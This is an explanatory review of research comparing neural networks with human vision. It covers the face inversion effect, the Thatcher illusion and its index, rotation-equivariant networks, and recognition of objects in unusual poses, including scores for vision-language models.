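| 10–99 | 240 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 100–999 | 422 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| 1,000–9,999 | 337 | 0.089 | 0.047 |
| 10,000–99,999 | 160 | 0.180 | 0.151 |

With fewer than ten training photographs, turning the faces upside down made essentially no difference. With tens of thousands, it lowered the score by 0.18, a large drop when guessing and perfect performance are only 0.5 apart. The gap grew mostly because performance on upright faces improved. Performance on inverted faces improved much less and levelled off at a low level. Children show a similar pattern as they grow up, and in the networks, at least, only the training pictures can explain the growing gap.

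The inversion effect for Asian faces also grew, although the networks had never seen any in training. What they learned from upright White faces must therefore have helped them with upright Asian faces too, but not as much. The networks were worse at telling upright Asian faces apart than upright White ones, and this gap grew from 0.016 to 0.175 over the same range of training. A similar gap for babies' faces grew from 0.016 to 0.191. These gaps are about as large as the inversion effect, but the comparison is rough because the tests used different photographs, with far fewer in the tests for race and age. Still, it suggests that upside-down faces are one of several kinds of unfamiliar face for these networks, and are not uniquely difficult.

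Guy and colleagues found no clear difference between training on photographs of many people and training on many views of a few. Each network learned from 10,000 photographs, in combinations ranging from 50 people with 200 photographs each to 1,000 people with 10 each. This evidence is weak because three of the five combinations had only one network.

The 0.18 figure also comes from a rather narrow set of networks. Of the 160 networks with the most training, 150 had each learned to recognize only 50 or 100 people. Face-recognition systems that match human performance typically learn from millions of photographs, and the experiment doesn't show whether the effect of inversion keeps growing, levels off or shrinks as training approaches that scale.

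### Do networks use the spacing of features?

A network could recognize upside-down faces less well than upright ones, as people do, but for different reasons. People may do worse partly because the spacing of features is harder to judge in an upside-down face. If networks ignored spacing, this explanation couldn't apply to them. There was some reason to expect them to ignore it, because networks trained on objects often rely more on surface texture, such as a cat's fur, than on overall shape.

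Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, tested this with two face-recognition networks of very different designs. They edited photographs of 48 women. In some versions, they moved the eyes closer together or further apart, or moved the mouth up or down. In others, they kept the spacing and replaced the eyes or mouth with another woman's. They then measured the cosine distance between the embeddings of opposite versions of the same face, such as the one with close-set eyes and the one with wide-set eyes.

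Both kinds of change affected the embeddings, but changes in spacing affected them more, especially when the mouth moved. Largely the same pairs of pictures differed most in both networks, with a correlation of 0.92.

The changes in spacing might just have been bigger changes to the picture, since the researchers had adjusted the spacing by eye until the change was just noticeable. A pixel-by-pixel comparison showed that the spacing changes were somewhat larger than the feature swaps, but this couldn't explain the whole result. For swapped features, the distance between embeddings was about the same as the distance between the original pictures, while for spacing it was clearly larger. Pixel distances and embedding distances are not really on the same scale, so the match for swapped features means little. It matters more that the gap between the two kinds of change was wider in the embeddings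 than in the pictures.

Strehle and colleagues suggest that the training task is responsible. A network has to ignore the differences between individual chairs to recognise a chair, but it has to use the differences between individual faces, including spacing, to recognise a person. This would fit the finding that inversion reduces performance most in networks trained to identify individuals.

However, Strehle and colleagues tested only upright faces, and they didn't give people the same test. In the studies they cite, people's sensitivity to spacing differed from their sensitivity to features only when faces were upside down. Testing whether inversion impairs networks for the same reason would require inverting the edited faces and checking whether the networks lose more of their sensitivity to spacing than to swapped features. In a follow-up, *Face-trained deep neural network shows human-like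 shape bias in face similarity judgments*, Strehle and Tong (2025) describe earlier findings on the related question of face shape as mixed, but they found that a network does resemble people in this respect.

### Is experience enough to explain the effect in people?

Guy and colleagues conclude that experience alone can produce a human-like inversion effect in an artificial system. Their networks developed the effect with no inborn knowledge of faces, so the effect by itself is not good evidence that people have an inborn face system or a kind of processing that only faces receive. Psychologists have sometimes treated it as a sign of one or the other.

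"Experience" has to mean more than exposure here, because Dobs and colleagues' face-detecting networks didn't develop the effect. The training procedure for Guy and colleagues' networks supplied the correct name for every photograph and adjusted the networks' weights whenever they got it wrong. A more exact claim would be that practice at identifying upright faces, with the right answers supplied, is enough to produce the effect.

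This doesn't show that people acquire the effect in the same way. A network with random weights has no preference for upright faces, so experiments on one can show what happens without an inborn preference, but not whether people have one. There is some evidence that they do. Guy and colleagues mention that babies prefer to look at upright faces shortly after birth, long before they have seen thousands of them. Duchaine and colleagues (2023) conclude that evolved mechanisms and experience both contribute to people's skill with upright faces.

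Guy and colleagues call their result a proof of principle, not a model of how the brain learns, and note that they made no direct comparison with people. So "human-like" describes the pattern of results, not the size of the drop in performance with inverted faces or the reason for it.

They also list several ways the networks' training differed from childhood. The networks learned from still photographs, whereas people see faces move and often hear a voice at the same time. Jiahui and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling naturalistic face processing in humans with deep convolutional neural networks*, raise a similar concern that nearly all studies in the field had used static images. People also learn most faces without anyone naming them. Recordings from head cameras show that babies see very few people in their first year, but see each of them a great many times. Abudarham and Yovel have begun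 to work on a network that also learns continuously from a small number of people.

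## Do networks notice when a face's features are upside down?

Some networks represent an upright face quite differently when its eyes and mouth are turned upside down, but the difference shrinks if the whole face is then turned upside down. People similarly find the change harder to notice in an upside-down face, as Thompson (1980) showed in *Margaret Thatcher* with a photograph of the British prime minister.

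### The illusion in people

Thompson made his picture from a spare campaign poster. According to Hachette Learning's *The Thatcher illusion*, he cut out the eyes and mouth intending only to move them, but by chance they ended up rotated by 180 degrees. Psychologists now call a face with upside-down eyes and mouth a Thatcherised face. It looks grotesque when upright, but when the whole picture is upside down, most people struggle to see anything wrong.

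Martinez-Conde writes in *Illusion of the Week* that when a Thatcherised face is upside down, its eyes and mouth are the right way up, so the brain's face neurons treat them as normal even though they don't match the rest of the face. Thompson, Anstis and colleagues (2009), in *Thompson's 1980 paper*, emphasise the mismatch more, arguing that the illusion can reveal a breakdown in how people perceive the arrangement of a face, as opposed to its separate features.

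*Revisiting the Perception of Upside-Down Faces* supports the second view. People saw faces at angles from upright to upside down and rated them from 1 (normal) to 7 (bizarre). Some faces were unaltered, some had whitened eyes and blackened teeth, and others had the eyes and mouth upside down or in the wrong place. Ratings for the unaltered faces, and for those with whitened eyes and blackened teeth, rose steadily as the faces turned. Ratings for the faces with upside-down or misplaced features changed abruptly between 90 and 120 degrees.

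The whitened eyes and blackened teeth are a useful control. Those faces looked more bizarre as they turned, whereas they should have looked less bizarre if inversion made every oddity harder to see. The researchers concluded that people process upright and inverted faces in qualitatively different ways, but Sekuler and colleagues dispute this. An abrupt change is easier to explain if the processing differs in kind than if people gradually become less efficient.

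### Neurons that match the illusion

Behavioural studies have found the illusion in rhesus monkeys too. In *Neural Correlate of the Thatcher Face Illusion in a Monkey Face-Selective Patch*, Taubert, Van Belle and colleagues (2015) looked for the illusion's source in the brain by recording from single neurons in two monkeys. They first used brain scans to find face patches, small regions that respond more to faces than to other things. They then recorded from a patch called ML, another called AL further forward in the brain, and the cortex between them.

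The monkeys saw four versions of six faces, with the face upright or inverted and the eyes upright or inverted. Every face had another face's eyes pasted into it, so all four versions had the same slight disturbance around the eyes. In ML, the 71 face-selective neurons responded more strongly, on average, to an upright face when its eyes were also upright. When the face was upside down, the orientation of the eyes made no difference. Face-selective neurons in AL and in the cortex between the patches didn't show this pattern.

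The eyes of an inverted face are lower on the screen, which might have explained the result. Taubert and colleagues therefore moved the upright faces down until their eyes were where the inverted faces' eyes had been. The neurons still responded more to upright eyes.

These recordings count against Martinez-Conde's explanation, at least for ML. If face neurons treated upright eyes as normal whatever surrounded them, they should have responded more to an inverted face with upright eyes than to one with inverted eyes. However, the recordings don't show that ML causes the illusion. The monkeys only had to keep looking at a red dot, so nobody knows whether they noticed the changes.

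### Turning the illusion into a number

Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, found a way to test for the illusion in a network that can't report what looks grotesque. If people notice the changed features only in an upright face, then a normal face and its Thatcherised version must seem further apart when both are upright than when both are inverted. The Thatcher index compares the distance between their embeddings in the two orientations:

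Thatcher index = (d_upright − d_inverted) / (d_upright + d_inverted).

Here d_upright is the distance between the normal and Thatcherised faces when both are upright, and d_inverted is the distance when both are upside down. Distances of 6 and 4 give an index of (6 − 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.2. A positive index matches human perception, and an index of zero means orientation makes no difference. Dividing by the sum makes it possible to compare layers whose values differ in size, since distances of 60 and 40 also give 0.2.

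The index is always zero for raw pixels. Jacob and colleagues used the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Suppose a normal face has three pixels, (4, 1, 7), and its altered version is (4, 3, 6). The differences are 0, −2 and 1, so the distance is √(0 + 4 + 1) = √5. Upside down, the faces become (7, 1, 4) and (6, 3, 4). The differences are 1, −2 and 0, so the distance is still √5. Inversion moves the differences without changing their size, so a positive index has to come from what the network does with the pixels.

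A network that processed each feature separately would also score about zero. When both faces are upright, the normal face has upright eyes and the Thatcherised face has upside-down ones. When both are inverted, it is the other way round. Either way, one face has upright eyes and the other has upside-down eyes, so the distance between the network's responses should be about the same. The index can be clearly positive only if the network's response to the eyes depends on the face around them, as it does for the neurons in ML.

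The Thatcher index is more specific than the inversion cost. A network could do badly on inverted faces just because its filters for eyes and mouths work only on upright features, but that alone would not give it a positive Thatcher index.

### Where the effect appears in a network

Jacob and colleagues made Thatcherised versions of 20 greyscale photographs by flipping the eyes and mouth vertically. They tested three networks of the same design, so any differences between them should come from training.

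| Network | What it learned | Thatcher index |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face | To identify people | Rose steadily through the layers and stayed high |
| VGG-16 | To classify objects | Positive in some middle and later layers, then weakly negative in the last two |
| VGG-16 with random weights | Nothing | No effect |

An accuracy test gives one result for a whole network, usually after researchers have retrained its final layer for the task. Researchers can calculate the Thatcher index at every layer without retraining, to find where dependence on orientation arises.

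In the object-trained VGG-16, the index became positive in the fourth of five blocks of convolutional layers. The network's filters are only three pixels wide, but units in later layers respond to larger parts of the image because each layer combines the previous layer's outputs and the network shrinks the image between blocks. By the fourth block, each unit responds to a patch 60 to 92 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide. That is probably large enough to include an eye and much of the face around it. A unit must cover both for its response to the eye to depend on the rest of the face.

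Jacob and colleagues have no firm explanation for why the effect then disappeared. They suggest that the middle layers carry out steps that the network needs to reach a classification but that aren't part of the classification itself. The monkey recordings are loosely similar, since the effect was present in ML but not in AL, which researchers regard as a later stage of face processing. But in VGG-Face, the effect lasted to the end of the network.

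Jacob and colleagues list the Thatcher effect in their abstract among the effects that appear after training on objects. However, they count an effect as present only if it appears in a network's last fully connected layer, and of the five object-trained networks, only GoogLeNet met this standard. VGG-16, AlexNet and two versions of ResNet did not. It is safer to say that training on objects seldom produces a Thatcher effect that lasts to the final layer, and that training on faces produced a strong one in the only face network they tested.

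Even VGG-Face's high index may reflect a general difficulty in telling inverted faces apart rather than anything specific to eyes and mouths. Tian and colleagues found that two of the network's last three layers barely distinguish inverted faces, so d_inverted may be small for almost any change, and whitening the eyes might also give a positive index. The rating study included whitened eyes for comparison, but Jacob and colleagues had no equivalent control.

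### Mirror images

The same method can show whether a network treats up and down differently from left and right. People and monkeys find an object more similar to its left-to-right mirror image than to its top-to-bottom one. Jacob and colleagues therefore defined a mirror confusion index:

mirror confusion index = (d_horizontal − d_vertical) / (d_horizontal + d_vertical).

Each distance is named after the axis of reflection, so d_horizontal is the distance between an object and its top-to-bottom flip, and d_vertical is the distance between the object and its left-to-right flip. If these distances are 9 and 6, the index is (9 − 6) / (9 + 6) = 0.2. A positive index means that the network represents the left-to-right flip as more similar to the original than the top-to-bottom flip.

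The mirror confusion test used 50 objects, each in its original position and turned by 90 degrees. Including both positions balanced out the effect of an object's shape, because flipping a long, thin object end to end changes the picture more than flipping it across its width. The mirror confusion index rose through the layers of the object-trained VGG-16, but not in the untrained network. All five object-trained networks showed mirror confusion in their final layer, including the four without a lasting Thatcher effect.

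Jacob and colleagues attribute both effects to regularities in the training pictures. A car may face left or right in a photograph, but it is rarely upside down. Many researchers also augment the training pictures with left-to-right flipped copies, which would strengthen mirror confusion. An object classifier therefore benefits from treating left and right alike and distinguishing up from down, but it gains little from detecting whether the eyes in a face match the face's orientation.

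### Is the effect specific to faces?

In *Thatcher's Britain*, Baker, Stone and Kaufman (2014) report strong Thatcher effects for things other than faces. The pictures needed only a familiar standard layout and a usual viewpoint. Diamond and Carey similarly attributed the large inversion effect for faces to a layout that all faces share and to practice with it. If Baker and colleagues are right, a network could show the Thatcher effect for anything it has learned in a standard arrangement.

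Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026) regard the question as unresolved. Their toolbox, *MindSet*, contains images and code for testing networks on 30 findings from the psychology of vision, including pictures for studying this question. Like Geirhos and colleagues' stars and moons, MindSet's pictures separate features that usually go together in ordinary photographs, such as shape and texture.

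The toolbox contains normal and Thatcherised faces, as well as Thatcherised words, in which one or more letters are rotated 180 degrees. When the whole word is turned upside down, those letters appear upright and the rest inverted, like the eyes in an inverted Thatcherised face.

An upside-down eye is still an eye, but inverting a letter in a word can make it a different letter. An upside-down n is a u, so "hand" becomes "haud". Letters such as o and x hardly change at all. Letters such as e and k are better for this test because they look wrong upside down without becoming other letters.

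Biscione and colleagues tested 15 networks on nine of the 30 experiments, but not on the Thatcher experiment. Jacob and colleagues calculated the Thatcher index only for faces, so their results can't settle the dispute either. A better test would compare a network trained on faces with one trained on printed words, using pictures of both. If each network had a positive index only for the category it had learned, that would support Baker and colleagues. It would also match Yovel and colleagues' finding that the ordinary inversion effect appeared only in the category each network had learned.

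### Comparing image generators with people

In October 2026, Fukiage's *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* extended the test to networks that generate pictures. It tested 16 image generators and nine video generators, including versions of Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Wan, and compared their results with people's ratings of the same faces. Jacob and colleagues could not make this comparison because their human data came from a different set of photographs.

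Many image generators learn by adding random noise to a picture and then predicting the noise. Others predict a related quantity, but all of them have a prediction error, called the loss, which tends to be lower for the kind of content they have learned to expect. Fukiage calculated each generator's average loss for a normal face and for its Thatcherised version, using the same random noise for both, and subtracted one from the other:

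loss difference = loss for the Thatcherised face − loss for the normal face.

If the loss is 0.118 for the altered face and 0.110 for the original, the difference of 0.008 means the generator predicts the altered face less well. The subtraction is essential because the loss also depends heavily on how complex a picture is. For example, blurring a photograph can lower the loss even though the result looks worse. The loss for a single face was therefore a poor guide to how natural people found it.

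The human ratings came from 143 people, after Fukiage excluded those whose answers agreed poorly with everyone else's. Each person rated 35 of the study's 140 faces upright and a different 35 upside down, in both the normal and the Thatcherised version, from 1 (very unnatural) to 5 (natural). They knew that the eyes and mouth might have been altered, and they were told not to tilt their heads. The ratings therefore measure how unnatural the changes seem to people looking for them, not how often people would notice them unprompted.

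The table shows how much the changes reduced people's ratings and raised the generators' losses. Fukiage put both measures on a common scale by dividing each difference by its standard deviation across all 280 pairs of pictures.

| Group | Upright faces | Inverted faces |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.73 | 1.09 |
| All 25 generators (median) | 2.24 | 0.84 |
| Five generators closest to people (median) | 2.44 | 0.91 |

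Inverting the faces reduced the effect by about 60% for both people and the median generator. In upright faces, the loss rose mostly around the altered eyes and mouth, and it rose much less there in inverted faces.

The generators' loss differences also correlated with the differences in people's ratings of individual pictures. The median correlation was 0.75 and the highest was 0.84. Much of this agreement comes from the gap between upright and inverted faces, and the median fell to 0.41 when that gap was removed. The losses therefore gave some indication of which faces people found most disturbing, but a much less precise one than the 0.75 correlation suggests.

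Fukiage compared the generators with 12 networks that produce embeddings, choosing for each the layer that best matched people's ratings. Even so, the five best embedding networks had a median correlation of 0.66, against 0.82 for the five best generators. The comparison is not entirely fair to the embedding networks, because the direction of a difference in loss can indicate whether a face looks worse, while a distance between embeddings shows only how much the face has changed.

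The JiT family of generators learned only from ImageNet, the same collection of object photographs that VGG-16 learned to classify. The largest JiT model reached a correlation of 0.58 with people's ratings, and smaller versions did less well. So a network can become sensitive to the orientation of facial features without training on a special collection of faces, although some ImageNet photographs do include people.

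VGG-16's training task may explain why this sensitivity faded in its last layers. A classifier only has to name the object in a picture, so it can discard the orientation of a person's eyes, while a generator like JiT has to predict the eyes. This explanation is tentative because JiT and VGG-16 also differ in design and the two studies measured different things.

A generator's response also depends on how much noise the picture contains. In 20 of the 25 generators, the loss difference was largest relative to its spread at a lower noise level than the one where it best matched people's ratings. Fukiage suggests that the generators form the overall layout at intermediate noise levels and the fine detail later. If so, a generator can be highly sensitive to altered eyes in a nearly clean picture partly because of small details that matter little to people.

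## Why do networks misread objects in unusual poses, and how do people cope?

An ordinary convolutional network can recognise a chair almost anywhere in a picture, but it may mistake the chair for something else if it has tipped over. The network applies its filters at every position but not at every angle. People recognise tipped-over chairs with little trouble, though more slowly than upright ones.

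### Why a filter works anywhere, but only one way up

Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, write equivariance as

Φ(T x) = T′ Φ(x).

Here x is the picture, Φ is a layer of the network, T is a change to the picture, such as a shift, and T′ is a matching change to the layer's output. The equation means that changing the picture before the layer gives the same result as changing the output after it. Invariance is the special case in which T′ leaves the output unchanged.

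Take a picture one pixel wide, with the values (9, 9, 2, 2, 2) from top to bottom. It is bright at the top and dark below. The filter (1, −1) multiplies a pixel by 1 and the pixel below it by −1, then adds the results. Sliding it down the picture gives

(0, 7, 0, 0).

The 7 marks the edge. If the edge moves down by one pixel, the picture becomes (9, 9, 9, 2, 2) and the output becomes (0, 0, 7, 0). The response is the same but one place lower, so the layer is equivariant to shifts.

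The original picture becomes (2, 2, 2, 9, 9) when turned upside down, and the filter outputs (0, 0, −7, 0). Convolutional networks commonly replace negative numbers with zero before the next layer, so that layer would receive (0, 0, 0, 0), as it would for a blank picture. A layer equivariant to inversion would have given the original response in reverse order, (0, 0, 7, 0).

A network trained on ordinary photographs will probably learn separate filters for edges that are bright above and dark below and for edges that are the reverse, because photographs contain plenty of both. Turning an image upside down causes more trouble in later layers, which respond to whole arrangements, such as a seat above four legs. Ordinary photographs rarely show those arrangements upside down, so the network is less likely to learn them that way.

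### Building rotation into the network

Cohen and Welling's solution is to make the network apply every filter in several orientations. In the example, that means adding the upside-down filter (−1, 1), which has the same weights in reverse order and so needs no extra learning. After negative numbers become zero, the outputs are:

| Picture | Filter (1, −1) | Filter (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (0, 7, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
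| Upside down | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 7, 0) |

Turning the picture over swaps the two outputs and reverses their order. This change is predictable, so the pair of filters is equivariant to inversion. The largest output value is 7 both before and after, so a final step that keeps only the maximum makes the answer invariant.

Cohen and Welling's networks use four copies of each filter, a quarter turn apart, or eight if they include mirror images. Filters in later layers respond to features with the right orientation relative to each other, and the network turns these combinations as a whole. Cohen and Welling trained three networks on 10,000 handwritten digits at random angles and tested them on 50,000 more. An ordinary network got 5.03% wrong, one that kept only the strongest orientation after every layer got 3.21% wrong, and one that did this only at the end got 2.28% wrong. A network that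 discards orientation early can no longer detect whether the parts of an object fit together. It would probably fail to distinguish a Thatcherised face from a normal one, because its eye detectors would respond equally to an upside-down eye.

The final step depends on the task. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) applies the same design to images of tissue, which has no right way up on a microscope slide. The network classifies a slide by combining the orientations so that its answer stays the same when the slide turns, but when it outlines a region of tissue, the outline has to turn with the slide.

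The designer of such a network must know in advance which changes to allow for, and the method is exact only for a fixed set of them, such as quarter turns. Rotation in depth is a more serious limit. If a truck is photographed upright and then on its side, the second photograph shows its roof or underside, which were hidden before, and no longer shows some other parts. Rearranging the pixels of the first photograph therefore cannot produce the second. Unlike an exact inversion, a change of pose can also remove information that a viewer needs to identify the object.

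### Learning rotation from examples

Augmenting the training set with rotated copies of its pictures requires no special network design and works well for the classes and angles that the copies cover. A network would be more useful if, after seeing some objects at every angle, it could recognise others at new angles. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, compare such a network to a child who handles toys in every position but sees heavy furniture in only a few.

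In one study, researchers rotated handwritten digits in equal steps through a full circle, then trained networks of three designs on all the pictures except the upright ones of a single digit, such as 5. With eight angles, the networks did well on new pictures of the kinds they had trained on but much worse on upright 5s. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the pictures didn't help. Using more angles did, but accuracy rose gradually, with no sudden jump to suggest the networks had learned that turning a digit doesn't change what it is.

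To explain this, Perin and Deny use a mathematical result about extremely wide networks. In the limit, such a network works by comparing a new picture with every training picture and combining their labels according to how similar they are. The network's design determines the measure of similarity, called a kernel. For two classes of pictures spaced evenly around a circle of poses, with one picture missing, the error on the missing picture is

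ε = λ_N⁻¹ / ⟨λ⁻¹⟩.

The λ values come from splitting the table of similarities into patterns that vary slowly or quickly around the circle. λ_N belongs to the fastest pattern, which alternates between the two classes. The angle brackets mean the average over all patterns. An error of 0 is perfect, and an error above 1 means the network picks the wrong class.

For example, suppose a network has seen a lamp both upright and upside down, but a chair only upright, and must classify the upside-down chair. Let s be the similarity between the two views of the same object, and d the similarity between any picture of the chair and any picture of the lamp. Each picture's similarity to itself is 1. The λ values for these four pictures are then 1 + 2d + s, 1 − s (twice) and 1 − 2d + s, the last of which is λ_N.

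If the two views of an object have little in common (s = 0.2) and the chair and lamp look fairly alike (d = 0.5), the values are 2.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. Their inverses average about 2, and the inverse of λ_N is 5, so the error is about 2.5 and the network misclassifies the chair as a lamp. If s is 0.6 and d is 0.1, the error is about 0.5 and the network classifies the chair correctly. In both cases the network learned nothing about turning things over from the upside-down lamp, which served only as another picture of a lamp.

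According to Perin and Deny, a network will therefore recognise a class at a missing angle if the class is different enough from the others and the network has seen it at close enough angles. This fits Yovel and colleagues' finding that training with tilts of up to 40 degrees still left a large drop in performance at 180 degrees.

The theory also covers convolutional networks. One that averages its responses over all positions has no error on shifted digits. Its error on rotated digits was low but not zero, and Perin and Deny speculate that the network detected local details that rotation doesn't change.

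Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning symmetries that aren't built into them. The evidence is good for handwritten digits and much weaker for anything larger. Their theory assumes that a network's measure of similarity stays fixed during training, but in real networks it changes. The theory still predicted the behaviour of small, normally trained networks quite well, though they accept that other networks or data might give a different result.

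### The 2022 test of unusual poses

By 2022, the best image networks had overtaken people on standard photo collections and were catching up on blurred or recoloured photos. Those distortions mostly preserve an object's overall structure. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, tested 38 networks on pictures in which that structure changed.

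Abbas and Deny took 3D computer models of 17 objects, including an airliner, a tank and a park bench, and turned each one about three axes in steps of two degrees. They showed each object against two suitable backgrounds and a plain grey one. They used only objects that a standard network classified correctly more than 90% of the time when the objects were within 10 degrees of upright, so failures at other angles are unlikely to be due to the 3D models looking artificial.

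Every network did worse on the unusual poses, by 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points and by 29.5 on average. Some of the mistakes were ones a person would be unlikely to make. Even the best network mistook a tank for a shield and a cannon for a harp.

That network, Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, learned from 300 million pictures, including rotated and slanted copies. The SWAG networks did slightly worse, although they learned from 3.6 billion pictures, with only cropped and flipped copies. The rotated copies may explain the difference, but the networks also differed in design and training method. Noisy Student was very good at recognising objects when the whole picture was rotated. It did less well when only the object was rotated and the background stayed upright, and it also had trouble when the object was rotated in depth.

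More augmentation would not easily have solved the problem, because software can rotate a photograph of a truck but can't use it to show the truck's underside. Abbas and Deny point out that designers would need a huge number of photographs of objects in odd positions, or a very large library of good 3D models, which did not exist at the time.

When objects turned in depth, the networks did worst at 90 degrees, not 180. A test of only upside-down objects would therefore have made them look more robust than they were.

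The background also affected the networks differently. Weaker networks did better when the background stayed upright while the object turned, presumably because they relied on familiar scenery. The best networks did better when the background turned with the object, which suggests that a mismatch between the two made recognition harder.

Turning and shrinking an object together reduced accuracy more than either change alone. For most networks, the probability of recognising an object with both changes was close to the product of the probabilities for each change. For example, a network that recognised 80% of turned objects and 70% of shrunken ones would recognise about 56% (0.8 × 0.7) of objects that were both. If the rule holds for more than two changes, a network that handles each one fairly well could still fail often when several occur together.

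The problem was smaller in videos of real objects. Abbas and Deny took about 10,000 frames from videos people had filmed while walking around household items and other objects. Networks were on average only 5.2 points less accurate on these frames than on a comparison set of mostly ordinary views, and four networks trained on very large collections did almost equally well on both. But people walking around a bench don't usually film it from below, so the videos contained fewer very unusual views.

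Abbas and Deny had no human scores for comparison, and some of their pictures may have been impossible for anyone to identify. A jeep seen from below, for example, could be almost any car.

### People with more and less time

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 51 kinds of object without a background, both upright and in random 3D rotations. Viewers chose between two names for each picture, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The wrong name was tempting because it came from the answers that Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2 had ranked highly.

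Twenty-four people took part. Half saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150 milliseconds, followed by half a second of flickering coloured squares. Everyone then did the task again with as much time as they wanted, which was about two seconds on average. The researchers gave the same choices to five image networks and seven vision-language models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

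| Viewer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five image networks (average) | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100 | 79.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
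| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |

With unlimited time, people did as well on unusual poses as on upright ones. With 150 milliseconds, their accuracy was still 98% on upright objects but had dropped about ten points on unusual poses. With 40 milliseconds, they did about as badly on unusual poses as the image networks did.

The choice of pictures put the networks at a disadvantage, because EfficientNet had got nearly half of the unusual poses wrong and other networks tend to make similar mistakes. Ollikka and colleagues therefore also compared people and networks on only the poses that EfficientNet had got right. The gap was smaller on these poses but still clear. People with unlimited time got nearly all of them right, while the best of the five image networks got 82%.

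The two Gemini models were an exception. They came close to the human score, so at least some neural networks can handle unusual poses. Nobody outside Google could tell how they did it. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that Gemini may have been trained on more pictures of rotated objects, or even on the 3D models used in the test, which were available online. Seeing the two names may also have helped, because a vision-language model can check each name against the picture. An image network can't do this because it scores a fixed list of 1,000 classes, so the researchers compared its scores for the two names.

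Rewording the question also changed the scores on the poses that EfficientNet had got wrong. Gemini's fell from 95% to 91%, and GPT-4o's rose from 76% to 78%. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The scores also measure only whether a model can identify an object, not whether it can tell which way up a whole picture is.

### What the flickering squares do

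The brain keeps processing a picture after it disappears, so a person who sees one for 40 milliseconds has longer than that to recognize it. Psychologists therefore follow the picture with a second pattern, called a backward mask, which is supposed to stop the processing.

Reeves (2008), in *An analysis of visual masking, with a defense of ‘Stopped Processing’*, describes an experiment in which this seems to have happened. People saw up to ten black discs for 20 milliseconds, then a mask of slightly larger discs. They could report only the first three or four discs, however many there were. When the mask limited them to four, they could tell six discs from ten only 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the discs were faint and there was no mask, people were right 82% of the time. The mask had cut off their counting, whereas faintness only made every disc a little harder to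 see.

But a mask can also blend with the picture and make it harder to see, much as lowering the contrast would. Reeves notes that this is typical of masks made of random noise, which Ollikka and colleagues used. Some of the errors after 40 milliseconds may therefore be due to blending rather than a lack of time. Blending is a less likely explanation for the errors after 150 milliseconds, because the eye combines light over only about 35 milliseconds (longer for colour). The ten-point loss after 150 milliseconds is therefore better evidence that unusual poses take longer to recognise, even though the loss after 40 milliseconds is larger.

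The comparison with unlimited time has a different weakness. In that part of the experiment, people saw the two names from the start and had already seen the pictures once. Ollikka and colleagues expect the earlier viewing to have made little difference. They may be right, but the rise from 88.4% to 98.9% can't be attributed to time alone. The comparison between 40 and 150 milliseconds doesn't have this problem, since both groups followed the same procedure.

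### Hurried people make different mistakes

If hurried people and networks score about the same, the first moments of human vision might work like an image network, which passes each picture through its layers once. Ollikka and colleagues tested this by checking whether people and networks failed on the same pictures.

Two viewers will agree on many pictures by chance. If viewer i is correct with probability p_i and viewer j with probability p_j, the chance that both are right or both are wrong is

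c_exp = p_i p_j + (1 − p_i)(1 − p_j).

The researchers compared this with the agreement they observed, c_obs:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Suppose two viewers are each right 70% of the time. They should agree on 0.49 + 0.09 = 58% of pictures by chance. If they actually agree on 79%, κ is 0.21 / 0.42 = 0.5. A κ of 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they succeed and fail on exactly the same pictures.

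The networks agreed with each other significantly more than with people who had seen the pictures for 40 milliseconds. The choice of pictures may have exaggerated this, since the researchers deliberately included many that one network, EfficientNet, had got wrong. Still, the five networks averaged 80.0% on the poses EfficientNet had got right and 54.2% on the ones it had got wrong, while people showed no significant difference between the two, even when they were hurried.

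Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people rely more on overall structure and networks more on detail. The networks labeled a stretcher "matchstick", perhaps because its legs look like matches, but people mostly got it right. Hurried people had trouble with jellyfish, which have roughly the outline of a lampshade, while networks could use the pattern on the jellyfish's body. The explanation is plausible and fits earlier work on texture, but it rests on looking through examples after the fact. Testing it would require varying the surface and the shape of the same objects separately.

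### How long it takes to name a tilted object

Jolicoeur (1985), in *The time to name disoriented natural objects*, found that people took longer to name line drawings the further the drawings were rotated from upright. The delay became much shorter with practice, but returned in full when people were shown new objects.

Rotating an object slows people's naming of it only slightly. In *Orientation Sensitivity at Different Stages of Object Processing*, each degree of rotation added 0.67 milliseconds to naming time, so people took 121 milliseconds longer to name an upside-down object than an upright one. They named between 84% and 92% of the objects correctly at each angle. The angle had no apparent effect on accuracy, so a test that measured only accuracy would have missed the effect of orientation.

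People seem to use mental rotation to decide whether two 3D shapes are the same. They might also recognise an object in an unusual pose by first turning it upright in their minds, with larger turns taking longer. But this would be an odd way to identify something, because a person who doesn't yet know what the object is can't know which way to turn it.

Jolicoeur, Corballis and Lawson, in *The influence of perceived rotary motion on the recognition of rotated objects*, found evidence against the idea that people recognize tilted objects by mentally rotating them upright. They made objects appear to spin, either by rotating them or by using the aftereffect of watching something rotate. The spin affected how quickly people could decide whether a tilted object would face left or right if it were upright, as expected if they were mentally rotating the object. It did not affect how quickly they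 could name the object.

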